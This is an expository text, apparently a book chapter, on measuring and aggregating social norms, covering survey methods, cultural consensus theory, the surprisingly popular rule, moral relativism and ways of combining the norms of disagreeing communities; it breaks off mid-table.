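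Researchers usually check a survey's translation by having a second person translate it back. Eriksson and colleagues did this for 30 languages in the 57-society study. Bursztyn's team prepared versions for 108 combinations of country and language, had native speakers review each one, and interviewed people in Brazil, Spain, Tanzania and Turkey about how they understood the questions. These checks can catch changes in meaning, but they are less likely to catch differences in strength, such as a local phrase for "extremely inappropriate" that sounds harsher than the English one. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem, though it gives less information.

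People also use rating scales differently. Some give high ratings to almost everything, and others rarely do. In the 57-society study, the researchers corrected for this by shifting each participant's ratings so that everyone had the same average. For example, if a participant's ratings averaged one point above the overall average, the researchers subtracted one point from each rating.

The correction assumes that a high average reflects a rating habit rather than a lenient view of behaviour. That was reasonable in a study that compared different responses to the same offence. It would have been a mistake in the 90-society study, because it would have erased one of the main findings, that some societies are more permissive overall. Without the correction, however, rating habits might explain part of the difference between Sweden and Ethiopia. A habit of rating everything high could not explain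 why the more permissive societies were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, but a habit of using the extremes of the scale might.

An experiment can reduce this problem by comparing people within each country first. In *Moral Mind*, Cappelen (2025) registered four such experiments, which Gallup ran with a target of 62,000 participants in 60 countries. In one, participants rate how morally acceptable a player's division of money in a dictator game is. They are randomly assigned to see a division with high or low inequality. If people in one country rate everything generously, they should do so in both cases, and the difference between the two average ratings will still show how much they object to inequality.

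In another experiment, participants divide earnings between two children who have done a small task. The children are both 7 or both 15, and one has earned more either by luck or by doing better. This would show whether countries disagree about the age at which children should be responsible for their performance. The other two experiments concern support for men or women who have fallen behind, and the importance of girls' or boys' willingness to compete. The registration describes the designs but contains no results. According to the registration, Gallup used web surveys in countries with adequate internet coverage and face-to-face interviews elsewhere, so the interview method will differ systematically between richer and poorer countries. Comparing two versions within each country also helps with this, since both groups of participants are interviewed by the same method.

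### Nations are not always communities

Nearly all of these surveys report results by country, mostly because researchers recruit participants that way. But people from the same country can disagree as much as people from different countries do. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) had 64,000 people in 60 countries divide hypothetical sums of money, to measure how far they favour people close to them over strangers. The answers varied greatly both within and between countries, almost entirely because people had different moral views about what they owed to those with different kinds of relationships to them. These views were related to age, gender and religiosity, so religious people or the young may sometimes be a more useful reference group than a nation.

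The survey of gender norms found large differences between men and women in the same country. In Jordan, 89 per cent of women but only 58 per cent of men thought women should be free to work outside the home, which puts Jordanian women closer to the worldwide average than to Jordanian men. In Israel, 66 per cent of women supported giving women priority for leadership jobs, compared with 27 per cent of men, so the majority of women disagreed with the majority of men.

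On some subjects, country averages are more informative. In the 57-society study, views about how to respond to an offender usually differed much more between countries than between cities in the same country or between students and other residents. But the researchers worked mainly in cities with universities, so they could not tell whether people in villages or poorer districts would have answered differently.

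## Turning many individual judgements into one community's norm

When researchers ask the members of a community what someone owes, they rarely get a single answer. To state the community's norm, they need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many judgements or standards into one. Averaging is the most familiar rule, and it works well enough if people differ only through rounding or small mistakes, but badly if they hold different standards.

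### Ten people and one euro

Suppose that ten people state their cheating thresholds for a sender who passes on €1, which gives the receiver €8.05. Seven require €1, so that the sender gets her money back. Three require €4.03, half of what the receiver has. (The students in Rome clustered around the same two figures.) The mean is €1.91, a standard that none of the ten holds. If the receiver returned €1.91 instead of €1, the same seven people would be satisfied and the other three would still feel cheated.

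The median, or middle answer, and the mode, the most common answer, are both €1, which is at least a standard that somebody holds. But neither reflects the minority's answers at all, and both would still be €1 if the three had demanded all €8.05. They can also change abruptly, as the table shows. In its last row, the seven lower answers are €0.80, €0.90, €1, €1, €1.10, €1.20 and €1.50.

| Thresholds | Mean | Median | Mode | People satisfied by a return of the mean |
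|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at €1, three at €4.03 | €1.91 | €1 | €1 | 7 |
| Five at €1, five at €4.03 | €2.52 | €2.52 | Tie | 5 |
| Four at €1, six at €4.03 | €2.82 | €4.03 | €4.03 | 4 |
| Seven around €1, three at €4.03 | €1.96 | €1.15 | €4.03 | 7 |

In the last row, the mode is half of the receiver's money, although seven people in ten want far less, because the three who want half all name the same figure while the others name slightly different ones. Rounding the answers to whole euros would bring the mode back to €1.

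Researchers can also require a set share of the group to agree before they declare a norm. Seven people out of ten are enough to make €1 the norm if the threshold is two-thirds, but if it is three-quarters, the group has no norm. The definitions of a norm that require "enough" people or a "significant proportion" don't specify a threshold, so researchers should choose one before they see the answers.

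The wording of the question can matter more than the level. Seven of the ten think €1 is all the receiver owes, but all ten think he owes at least that much. A fair summary is that the group has a norm of repaying the sender, and that three in ten think the receiver owes half. This summary is slightly longer than an average but keeps almost all the information.

Some disagreements have no shared minimum. *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* (Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, 2023) mentions people who think diners should empty their plates at the end of a meal and people who think diners should leave some food. No amount of leftover food satisfies both groups, and a guest who left the average amount might offend everyone.

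### One norm, two norms or none

Two popular answers do not always mean two norms. If raters call two different actions appropriate, Charness and colleagues point out, there may be two separate norms or a single norm that allows both actions. To find out, researchers need to know how the same person rates both. For example, two villages of 100 people could have these views about what to do with a runny nose in public:

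| What people approve of | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Only blowing one's nose | 50 | 0 |
| Only sniffing | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 |

In each village, 50 people approve of blowing one's nose and 50 approve of sniffing, so separate survey results for each action would look identical. But Village A has two opposed camps, each approving of only one action, while Village B is divided between relaxed people who approve of both and strict people who approve of neither.

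Even in Village A, the camps have their own norms only if their members expect the same standard of one another. Fifty people who each believe that nobody else minds sniffing share only an opinion. The case for two norms is strongest when the same people agree with one another on several questions and can predict one another's answers. If the answers form no stable groups and people cannot predict what others will say, the right finding is that there is no norm.

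In the Norm-Drawing Task, participants draw a whole profile for each norm, which keeps each person's ratings together. The task also rewards them for reporting minorities. Participants divide 100 group members among the profiles, and their chance of winning a prize is the overlap between their division and the average one. If the average is 70 people for one norm and 30 for another, someone who puts all 100 on the majority's norm has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while someone who answers 70 and 30 is certain to win.

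Panizza and colleagues gave this task to 820 Americans, using a dictator game and a three-player game, each with and without a charity as a recipient. On average, participants assigned no single norm more than 41 of the 100 people in any of the four versions. Yet the average of all the profiles in the ordinary dictator game looked much like the ratings that the coordination method produces, so the usual pattern of average ratings can appear even when no norm has a majority. Participants who thought there was only one norm also punished offenders more often and more severely than those who thought there were several.

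The task probably overstates how much people disagree. Each of the dictator's five actions can get one of three ratings, which makes 243 possible profiles, and two people count as having different norms even if they differ only on whether one action is inappropriate or neutral.

### Weighting people by what they know

All of these summaries count everyone equally, which is a mistake if some people know a community's standards much better than others. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a method for anthropologists who know neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. Their cultural consensus theory relies on the fact that people who know a subject agree. Tennis players give similar answers to questions about tennis, whereas people who have never played guess and agree only by chance.

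The theory makes three assumptions. The same answers are correct for everyone in the group, where "correct" means whatever their culture holds. People answer independently. And each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability that she knows the answer to any given question. When she doesn't know, she guesses. On yes-or-no questions, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ will therefore give the same answer with probability

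P = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which means that 2P − 1 = D₁D₂. The researcher can observe P, but one pair of people gives only the product of their competences. Three people are enough to separate them.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86 per cent of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 70 per cent. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that include Ana's competence and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of her competence, so hers is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.8 and Carla's 0.5. The researcher can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, and the statistical technique of factor analysis finds the competences that fit best.

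The next step is to infer the answers. Each person's vote gets the weight ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], which is 2.94 for Ana, 2.20 for Ben and 1.10 for Carla. If Ana says yes and the others say no, the answer is no, by 3.30 to 2.94. If Ana's competence were 0.95, her weight would be 3.66 and she would outvote them both.

Finally, the researcher checks whether there is one shared standard. If there is, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone should have a positive value on it. Romney and colleagues ask for a first factor several times as large as the second. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives three to one as the usual minimum ratio.

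In a test on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions, the competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' real scores. The method got one of the 40 answers wrong because most of the students believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, and it cannot correct a mistake that most people share. This limitation matters less for norms, where no correct answer exists apart from what the community holds.

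The check was useful in a Guatemalan town where residents had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 of them said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69 per cent of the variation and the second 8 per cent, so they were drawing on one set of beliefs. When 23 of them said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first factor explained only 23 per cent and the second 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative values. Many writers had taken beliefs about hot and cold remedies to be shared in Latin America. Romney and colleagues looked for a second culture by analysing the other 12 people separately, but they did not share one standard either. Because 12 of the 23 thought diabetes did not need a cold remedy, a simple majority vote would have recorded that as a local belief, even though the residents had no shared standard.

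### Dissenters and subgroups

Cultural consensus theory gives the most weight to people who agree with everyone else, so it can be accused of favouring conformists. This weighting is reasonable for factual knowledge but can be unfair for norms, because someone who knows the community's standard and rejects it gives the same answers as someone who has never learned it. Romney and colleagues accept that their model does not suit personal preferences. Asking people what their community thinks is owed, instead of what they themselves think, solves part of the problem, since a dissenter can answer that question as competently as anyone.

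A subgroup with its own norm is harder to protect. Suppose the ten people from the trust game answer 40 yes-or-no questions about repaying others, and nobody answers by mistake. All ten agree on 32 questions, but on the other eight the three who want half give the opposite answer to the seven. The first factor is then about five times as large as the second and everyone has a positive value on it, so the group meets the test for a single culture. The model estimates a competence of about 0.98 for each of the seven and about 0.72 for each of the three, as if the three knew the norm less well. On the disputed questions it therefore gives each of the seven more than twice as much weight as each of the three, and it returns the majority's answers with near certainty. The ratio of the first factor to the second would fall below three to one only if the three disagreed with the others on more than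 roughly a third of the questions.

Asking the same questions again later could help distinguish people who disagree with the majority because their subgroup has its own settled norm from people who guessed. James Boster, who studied how Aguaruna people name varieties of manioc, found that those who agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers, as one would expect if agreement comes from knowledge. Members of such a subgroup would also repeat their answers, but people who had guessed would not.

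Later versions of the theory model several cultures directly. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) adapts it to ordered ratings, such as a scale of appropriateness, and allows subgroups to have different correct answers. The model estimates both which subgroup each person belongs to and what that subgroup believes. In the example above, it could treat the three as competent members of a second culture.

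The researcher still has to know how many cultures to look for. The older method counts the large factors, but this works poorly when many answers are missing, according to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024). The paper's alternative starts from a "stick-breaking" process, which treats the population as a stick and breaks off a random share for the first culture, then a random share of what is left for the second, and so on without a fixed limit. The answers then determine how many of these cultures have members. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a related model that also predicts a group's views on items nobody has rated, by comparing those items with similar ones.

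These models sort people by their answers, so they can identify groups who think alike. They do not show whether the members of a group hold one another to the standard. To find that out, researchers would still have to ask about normative expectations.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

A different approach compares people's answers with their predictions of other people's answers. Prelec proposed it in 2004 as a way of paying people for honest opinions, and later used the same idea to choose between answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered.

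Suppose that 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90 per cent if it were. People know these two figures but not which situation they are in, so they predict something in between, say 80 per cent on average. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 per cent say yes. "No" gets 40 per cent instead of the predicted 20, so the "surprisingly popular" rule correctly selects "no". The rule works because the average prediction always falls between the two possible figures, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out for two possible worlds. The true answer is therefore always more common than people predicted.

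The payment scheme is called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards people for accurate predictions and adds a score for their own answer, equal to the logarithm of the answer's actual frequency divided by its predicted frequency. If 60 per cent of people answered "yes" but everyone had predicted 80 per cent, those who answered "yes" would score ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.29, and those who answered "no" would score ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. In theory, this encourages honesty. People reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who holds a view will tend to expect it to be more common than others predict, and will therefore expect her true answer to score best. The scheme could help measure norms because it lets researchers pay people for reporting their personal normative beliefs, for which the two-step method pays nothing.

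Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48 per cent fewer on state capitals. With the artworks, majorities were too reluctant to call a work expensive. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

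This rule does not favour conformists. Seung told PsyPost that it is "elitist" in the sense that it tries to identify people with expert knowledge, although it makes no assumption about who they are. But all four subjects have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. By contrast, if three people in ten say that a receiver owes half, they have not discovered a fact about repayment that the other seven missed.

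Applied to opinions, the rule can give strange results, because the norm can change when nobody's view of what is owed has changed, only their guesses about one another. If the ten people predict on average that 20 per cent of them will demand half, the actual 30 per cent is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects half as the norm against the wishes of seven people. If they predict 40 per cent, the norm is €1, which excludes the minority's view as completely as a majority vote would.

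The rule is also easy to manipulate. If everyone honestly predicts that 35 per cent will demand half, the rule selects €1. But if the three who want half instead predict 0 per cent, the average prediction falls to 24.5 per cent and the rule selects their standard. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this, but a few euros may not deter people who care about the outcome.

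The surprisingly popular rule makes more sense when the question is what the norm is and some people are better placed to know. For example, many residents of a village might have just arrived, and most of these newcomers might guess that a receiver owes only what the sender sent, as in the places they came from. The long-term residents know that the village expects half and that the newcomers will get it wrong. A majority vote would give the newcomers' answer, while the surprisingly popular rule would give the right one. Cultural consensus theory could fail here because the newcomers would agree with one another and so look competent.

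When people give their own opinions, a large gap between answers and predictions is better treated as a sign of misperception than as a way to pick the norm. All of Dawes's landlords said they would rent to unmarried couples, 50 points above the predicted share, so "yes" was the surprisingly popular answer. That gap shows pluralistic ignorance, but not which view was the landlords' norm.

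## Whether a community's norm ought to be followed

Suppose researchers have measured a village's views without error. They have found that almost everyone thinks a receiver ought to return half of his money, and that the villagers are right about one another's views. A receiver there could accept all of this and still ask whether he ought to return half. He would know only what people think he ought to do. To conclude that he ought to do it, he needs a further premise, such as that people should do what their neighbours think right. Another survey could not establish that premise, because it would only show how many people accept it.

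A community's acceptance of a norm does not by itself show that people ought to follow it. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, applies it to norms. The members of a slave society publicly accept the rules of slavery, but their acceptance does not make those rules morally valid. Anyone who thinks that a norm binds people therefore has to name a moral principle that explains why its acceptance matters.

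Asking people for their judgements, instead of watching what they do, keeps researchers from mistaking what is common for what a community approves of. But the finding that most villagers think a receiver ought to return half is still a fact about the villagers, like the finding that most receivers return a third, and neither establishes how much a receiver ought to return.

People easily move from believing that a behaviour is common to believing that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition describes experiments in which American and Chinese children and adults, after learning that a behaviour was common in a group, judged members who behaved differently more harshly. A norm's survival does not show that it is good, either. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that if enough people punish those who break a rule, the rule can last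 whatever it requires, even if it harms the group. A long-lived rule may well be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from its effects.

### Three claims that people call relativism

Many people would appeal to relativism to get from the fact that a community has a norm to the conclusion that the norm ought to be followed, but "relativism" covers three separate claims. The table applies them to two imaginary societies. In the first, people think that a receiver with 30 units owes 15, and in the second they think he owes 10.

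| Claim | Applied to the two societies |
|---|---|
| Descriptive relativism | Their moral standards differ. |
| Metaethical relativism | "A receiver ought to return 15" is true relative to the first society's standards and false relative to the second's. |
| Deference to local standards | Anyone who plays in the first society ought to return 15, and anyone who plays in the second ought to return 10. |

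The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the descriptive claim more strongly, as the view that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. Philosophers usually discuss a weaker form of the third claim, which Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) describes as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. Leaving people alone is easier to justify than joining in, and a vegetarian, for example, can let her neighbours eat meat without eating it herself.

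Moral disagreement between communities does not establish that moral truth is relative to a community. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Their duties differ, but both may follow from one principle, that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. Other disagreements come from mistakes about facts, and better information could settle them. Even if some disagreements would remain once everyone knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly, perhaps nobody knows the moral truth, or there is none.

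If metaethical relativism were true, a community's standards would help to make moral judgements true, which would narrow the gap between a community's norms and what people ought to do. Even so, a relativist could not infer moral truths directly from a survey, because what people think their moral code requires can differ from what its fundamental standards imply. Before the American Civil War, some opponents of slavery could argue from values that other Americans already held. A poll of the time might have found majority support for slavery without revealing what those values implied.

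### Harman's relativism

Gilbert Harman, a well-known defender of relativism, argues that two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no more basic demand they share explains the difference. If Jack owes George ten dollars and Mary does not, that is no evidence for relativism, because both ought to pay their debts and only Jack borrowed the money.

Harman's first premise is that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a mental defect such as irrationality. His second is that people with none of these failings sometimes reject a demand that others accept. It follows that the demand doesn't apply to these people, though it does apply to those who accept it. Drawing on Richard Brandt's study of Hopi ethics, Harman suggests that typical middle-class Americans accept a strong demand not to make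 animals suffer needlessly, whereas a typical Hopi does not. He is inclined to think that some professional criminals likewise reject the demand not to kill, without being ignorant or confused.

One objection is that something must explain why a demand applies to one person and not another, and that this explanation will itself be a moral principle covering both. Harman replies that the explanation is only that people should be rational, and that it is rational for them to accept different demands because they start from different commitments.

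The criminals are a bigger problem for Harman. On his view, people misuse moral language when they say it is wrong of a hired killer to kill and judge him by a morality he does not accept. Harman defends the first premise by arguing that a moral demand gives a person a compelling reason to act, and that a person has such a reason only if sound reasoning could lead him to act on it. Many philosophers reply that a demand can apply to someone even if it could not move him. The judgement that a hired killer does wrong seems at least as secure as the premise that would rule it out.

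Harman's theory also gives little support to deference. It holds that a demand applies to a villager because she accepts it, or would if she reasoned well, so her neighbours' acceptance is not enough. He finds it implausible that an act is wrong for someone whenever her society's principles imply that it is. He doubts that this view is even a form of relativism, since it looks like a moral principle meant for everyone.

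### Wong's relativism

David Wong gives communities a larger role but limits what they can make right. He thinks moralities exist to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that several moralities can do this. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he calls these a "bounded plurality" of true moralities. Traditions that put family and community first may share many values with traditions that put individual autonomy and rights first, but rank them differently.

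One of the limits applies to the trust game. Wong argues that people are partly self-interested and have to cooperate, so any adequate morality must include reciprocity, the return of good for good in some proportion. A society in which nobody owed anything for a favour would fail this test. But the test would not determine whether a receiver owes 10 units or 15, and a community's own culture can decide such questions. A survey could then show which of the acceptable moralities a community has, but not whether its morality is acceptable.

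### Why deference does not follow

We cannot work out how to act just from the fact that two societies disagree, and metaethical relativism does not help much. A relativist who denies that any moral demand holds for everyone cannot consistently claim that everyone must defer to local standards. She could say that deference is right relative to some societies, but it would be wrong relative to a society whose morality required it to impose its ways on others.

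Relativists also disagree about whose standards count. On the more common version of relativism, the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of the person who makes it. A visitor who condemns a local custom by her own country's standards could then be right, so relativism would give her no reason to follow the custom.

In a 1984 book, Wong tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding a moral principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, assuming the others were rational and well informed. Suppose one society values a free press and another restricts the press for the good of the community. If each view is true only relative to its own society, the first society may have no justification that the second has reason to accept, and so should not interfere. In this argument, the principle forbids the interference,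 and relativism extends the principle to more cases. Wong derived the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist.

His later work defends "accommodation", or keeping peaceful relations with people one disagrees with, learning from them and compromising. He argues that every adequate morality must value this because moral disagreement is inevitable and morality has to promote cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument relies on the part of his theory that applies to everyone.

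Some studies have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant than people who think moral truth is universal. This psychological finding does not show that relativism implies tolerance, or the reverse. Someone who thinks a foreign custom is wrong everywhere can also think that outsiders have no right to suppress it.

### The case for local norms without relativism

Someone who rejects relativism can still have good reasons to follow local norms. One is that people rely on them. A sender may pass on all her money because receivers in her village normally return half. If the receiver knows this and keeps everything, she loses her money because she relied on him.

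This reason holds only where people rely on the norm. Valentini imagines a waiter who knows that a customer never tips. The customer disappoints no expectation by leaving nothing again, although the norm still requires him to tip. The students in Rome expected fewer than half of receivers to return enough to keep them from feeling cheated, so many senders there cannot have been relying on that. Because the appeal to reliance depends on empirical expectations, it may be weakest for the norms that people break most.

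Norms also settle questions that have several acceptable answers. In a case from Valentini's *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, a family at a campsite uses an absent neighbour's barbecue and pots, then puts everything back, and he never finds out. A rule that allowed harmless borrowing would be just as acceptable as one that forbids it, so morality alone does not make the borrowing wrong. Most people will probably still feel that the family wronged him, because the existing norm lets owners decide who uses their things. Even Martha Nussbaum, who defends a single objective account of the human good, concedes that some virtues have more than one correct form and that a community's practices may determine which applies.

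Valentini's father-in-law once stopped at a red light late at night in a German village, with no other car or person in sight. Driving on would not have endangered or disappointed anyone. On what Valentini calls the deflationary view, norms matter only because they protect people, coordinate them or create expectations, so he had no duty to stop. She thinks this view misses something. When she took off her shoes in a Hindu temple or queued for a British bus, she felt that she owed it to the people who wanted things done that way.

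She turns this feeling into an argument about respect. People express who they are through their commitments, so others have a duty to respect those commitments. A norm exists because enough people are committed to it as a general standard, so breaking it fails to respect them. The duty applies only if their commitment is genuine and morally permissible and respecting it is not too burdensome, and other reasons can outweigh it. The duty is stronger when the norm matters more to people's sense of who they are, which is why swearing in a sacred place is worse than jumping a queue.

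This comes close to an argument from self-government, and Valentini extends it to states, arguing that a country that peacefully annexed another would wrong the citizens committed to their state's sovereignty, even if it left every individual as well off as before. The argument is less secure for informal norms. A people governs itself when its members can change their rules, but nobody voted on most norms, and punishment can preserve a rule that few would choose. The argument is strongest where members can criticise a norm openly and change it.

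Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, questions whether people have a basic duty to honour one another's convictions. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that the resulting duties are "strikingly weak", far weaker than the obligation to obey the law. Valentini accepts that the duty to stop at an empty crossing is weak. This matters little when compliance takes a few seconds, but respect for a norm could hardly require a large sacrifice by itself. Valentini considers a society that expects adult children to give up a great deal to care for their parents. She thinks the children's obligations would come mainly from the parents' need and from the expectations and tacit agreements within the family.

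### A harmful norm

A caste society may forbid people of lower castes to have contact with people of higher castes. The higher castes may rely on this rule and care deeply about it, and it may have governed everyone's behavior for centuries. These facts don't give lower-caste people a duty to keep away, because nobody can legitimately expect others to accept an inferior status, and people don't owe respect to a commitment that denies their equal standing.

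The case for local authority depends on words such as "legitimate" and "permissible", which the caste society's own norms cannot define. It therefore needs a standard that is not local, which some business ethicists call a hypernorm. People who accept this can still disagree about the limits of local authority. Wong tests his theory on female genital cutting and abortion, where the answer is far less obvious than it is for slavery.

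A harmful norm can still affect what someone should do. A foreigner who publicly defies the caste rule may bring reprisals on the people he means to help. That danger is a good reason for caution, but it gives the norm no authority.

### A norm that most members privately reject

In cases of pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a rule but think that others accept it. There may still be a reason to follow the rule, because people may rely on it and suddenly breaking it may cause real trouble. But following it does not show respect for the community's commitments, since few members are committed to it. Valentini regards such a norm as in some sense an illusion. Bicchieri would still call it a norm, but this disagreement over the word does not change the reasons for or against complying.

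The Saudi men underestimated one another's support for women working outside the home. A foreign company that refused to hire women out of respect for Saudi opinion would therefore be deferring to a view that most of those men did not hold, and would give everyone another reason to think that they did. The company might still have to consider how a woman's relatives or neighbours would treat her if she took the job, but she can judge that risk better than the company can.

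### A visitor who belongs to two communities

Valentini describes a Japanese tourist in a German restaurant. Tipping would be wrong at home and makes him uncomfortable, but the Germans around him expect it. Respect for people's commitments gives him reasons both to tip and not to, since his own commitments count as well as the Germans'. She concludes that he should tip, because strangers cannot know one another's private commitments, while a rule of following local norms is public and easy to apply. The rule holds even if he cares more about not tipping than the Germans care about tips.

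She adds that asking him to adapt wrongs him only very slightly, but that the wrong becomes serious when the visitor is a refugee who has to give up much more. Refugees should generally follow permissible local norms, but the host country should look for reasonable ways to reduce what it asks of them. "When in Rome" is therefore a convenient default that people can sometimes set aside. It works best when it is clear from the place whose norms apply. If two Japanese colleagues exchange gifts in Berlin, for example, they have much less reason to follow German customs.

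Relativism is of limited help when a person's communities disagree. Her religion and her nation may take opposite views of abortion, and a relativist has to explain which view is true for her. Harman mentions Antigone, the heroine of Greek tragedy whose duty to bury her brother conflicts with the king's command. If she accepts two moralities, he says, conflicting judgements about her can both be true, each relative to one of them. This describes her predicament accurately but does not tell her which morality to follow.

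### Who speaks for a community?

All these arguments assume that a community has a view to respect. Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, attacks the idea that cultures are sealed units, which she thinks relativists need. Cultures borrow from one another and contain contradictions. Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, argues that treating a culture as if it had a fixed essence harms feminist aims, and that some forms of cultural relativism do this. If an outsider accepts one account of what a culture requires, women in that culture who reject the account can look like traitors to it when they are taking part in an argument within it.

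Unequal power makes the problem worse. Harman has elsewhere traced moral demands to implicit agreements, but weaker parties may agree to unfair terms because they have no better option. People also tend to copy those of high rank, so a norm can spread from the powerful to others without being forced on them. Some people even support norms that harm them. Valentini cites South Asian women who accept that their husbands and sons should have first claim on food. Several writers attribute this acceptance to oppressive relations between the sexes.

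Her answer is to ask whether people would still support the norm on reflection and without a penalty for breaking it. This test is sensible but hard to carry out. A woman who has never known another arrangement may sincerely say yes, and a researcher who discounts her answer substitutes his own judgement for hers.

One reply is that the objection applies more to self-appointed spokesmen than to norms. Instead of asking a village elder what the village thinks, researchers can ask everyone in private and report men's and women's answers separately. In Jordan, this revealed a wide gap between men and women over women's freedom to work. The coordination method is poorly suited to this purpose because it can hide dissent.

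People can also exaggerate how divided communities are. Members who argue about marriage or religion may agree completely about queues and debts, and a rule about queues rarely helps anyone dominate others. Narayan's warning also applies to a community's critics. An outsider who condemns a whole culture for a practice that many of its members oppose assumes that the practice represents the culture, as does the conservative who defends it as tradition.

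When people are asked whether they support a norm, the answers of those it burdens matter most. If nine-tenths of a town support a rule and the other tenth do all the work it requires, the overall level of support is weak evidence that the rule deserves respect. Strong support among that tenth would be much better evidence, provided they could have said no without being punished.

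## Rules for combining the standards of communities that disagree

A company with staff in several countries may need a single rule for people whose communities disagree about what people owe one another. Even if each community's norm deserves respect, someone has to choose how to combine the norms or decide to keep them separate.

Suppose members of three communities play the trust game together. A sender passes on 10 units and the experimenter triples them, so the receiver has 30. Community A has 60 members, who think the receiver must return at least 10. B has 30 members, who think he must return at least 15. C has 10 members, who think he owes nothing. Everyone within a community agrees, so there is no need to summarise differing opinions within it.

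### One rule for three communities

| Rule | Required return | Communities whose standard this return meets | Their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, counting people equally | 10.5 | A and C | 70 |
| Mean, counting communities equally | 8.3 | C | 10 |
| Median community | 10 | A and C | 70 |
| Strictest standard | 15 | A, B and C | 100 |
| Only duties that all three impose | None | C | 10 |

The mean that counts people equally is (60 × 10 + 30 × 15 + 10 × 0)/100 = 10.5, and the mean that counts communities equally is (10 + 15 + 0)/3 ≈ 8.3. Of the 100 people, 90 think 8.3 is too little, even though it looks like a compromise. A sender from A wants her money back, and a return of 8.3 leaves her with a loss. A return of 10.5 is harmless but odd, since the extra half unit above 10 costs the receiver money without meeting anyone else's standard.

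Counting communities equally gives each member of C six times as much influence as each member of A. That could be fair if the communities were parties to an agreement, like states with one vote each in an assembly, or if a small group would otherwise lose every vote. Equal counting fits less well with Valentini's argument that norms deserve respect because people are committed to them, since that argument seems to give no reason to weigh the commitments of ten people as heavily as those of sixty.

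The strictest standard appears to satisfy everyone because the table counts only people who would think a return too small. Under this standard, a receiver from C would have to give up half his money for a debt his own community does not recognise, and a sender from A would get 5 units more than she thinks she is owed.

### What everyone permits and what everyone requires

Community A permits any return from 10 to 30, B permits 15 to 30, and C permits anything. All three permit a return of 15 or more, so a receiver who wants to avoid breaking anyone's norm can return 15. This does not make returning 15 a duty. C imposes no duty, so the three communities have none in common. If C required a return of at least 5, that would be the common duty, but the smallest return that all three permit would still be 15.

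A promise to follow "the values all our communities share" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean doing only what everyone permits, which here requires a return of at least 15, or enforcing only what everyone requires, which here means enforcing nothing. Both policies can be reasonable. A company can choose to meet the highest standard among its customers at its own expense, but it needs a better reason to punish a customer than that someone objects to what the customer did.

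A fourth community, D, has 20 members, who think a receiver must return exactly what the sender sent. They condemn returning more because it turns a favour into a loan at interest. Once D is included, no return is acceptable to everyone, because D permits only 10 and B permits nothing below 15. The diners who disagree about clearing their plates have the same problem. There is also no longer a strictest standard, since B is stricter about returning too little and D about returning too much.

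A return of 10 breaks the standard of B's 30 members, and a return of 15 breaks that of D's 20, so anyone who wants to offend as few people as possible should choose 15. But 80 of the 120 people, the members of A and D, say that the receiver owes 10. Minimising offence therefore gives a different answer from following the most common view of what is owed, and we can't determine which aim is better by counting people more carefully.

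### Voting on the options

These problems belong to social choice theory, which studies how groups such as electorates and courts can reach coherent collective preferences or judgements (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Much of the theory concerns preferences, so suppose that A, B and C each have one vote and rank three possible returns.

| Community | Best | Middle | Worst |
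|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 15 |

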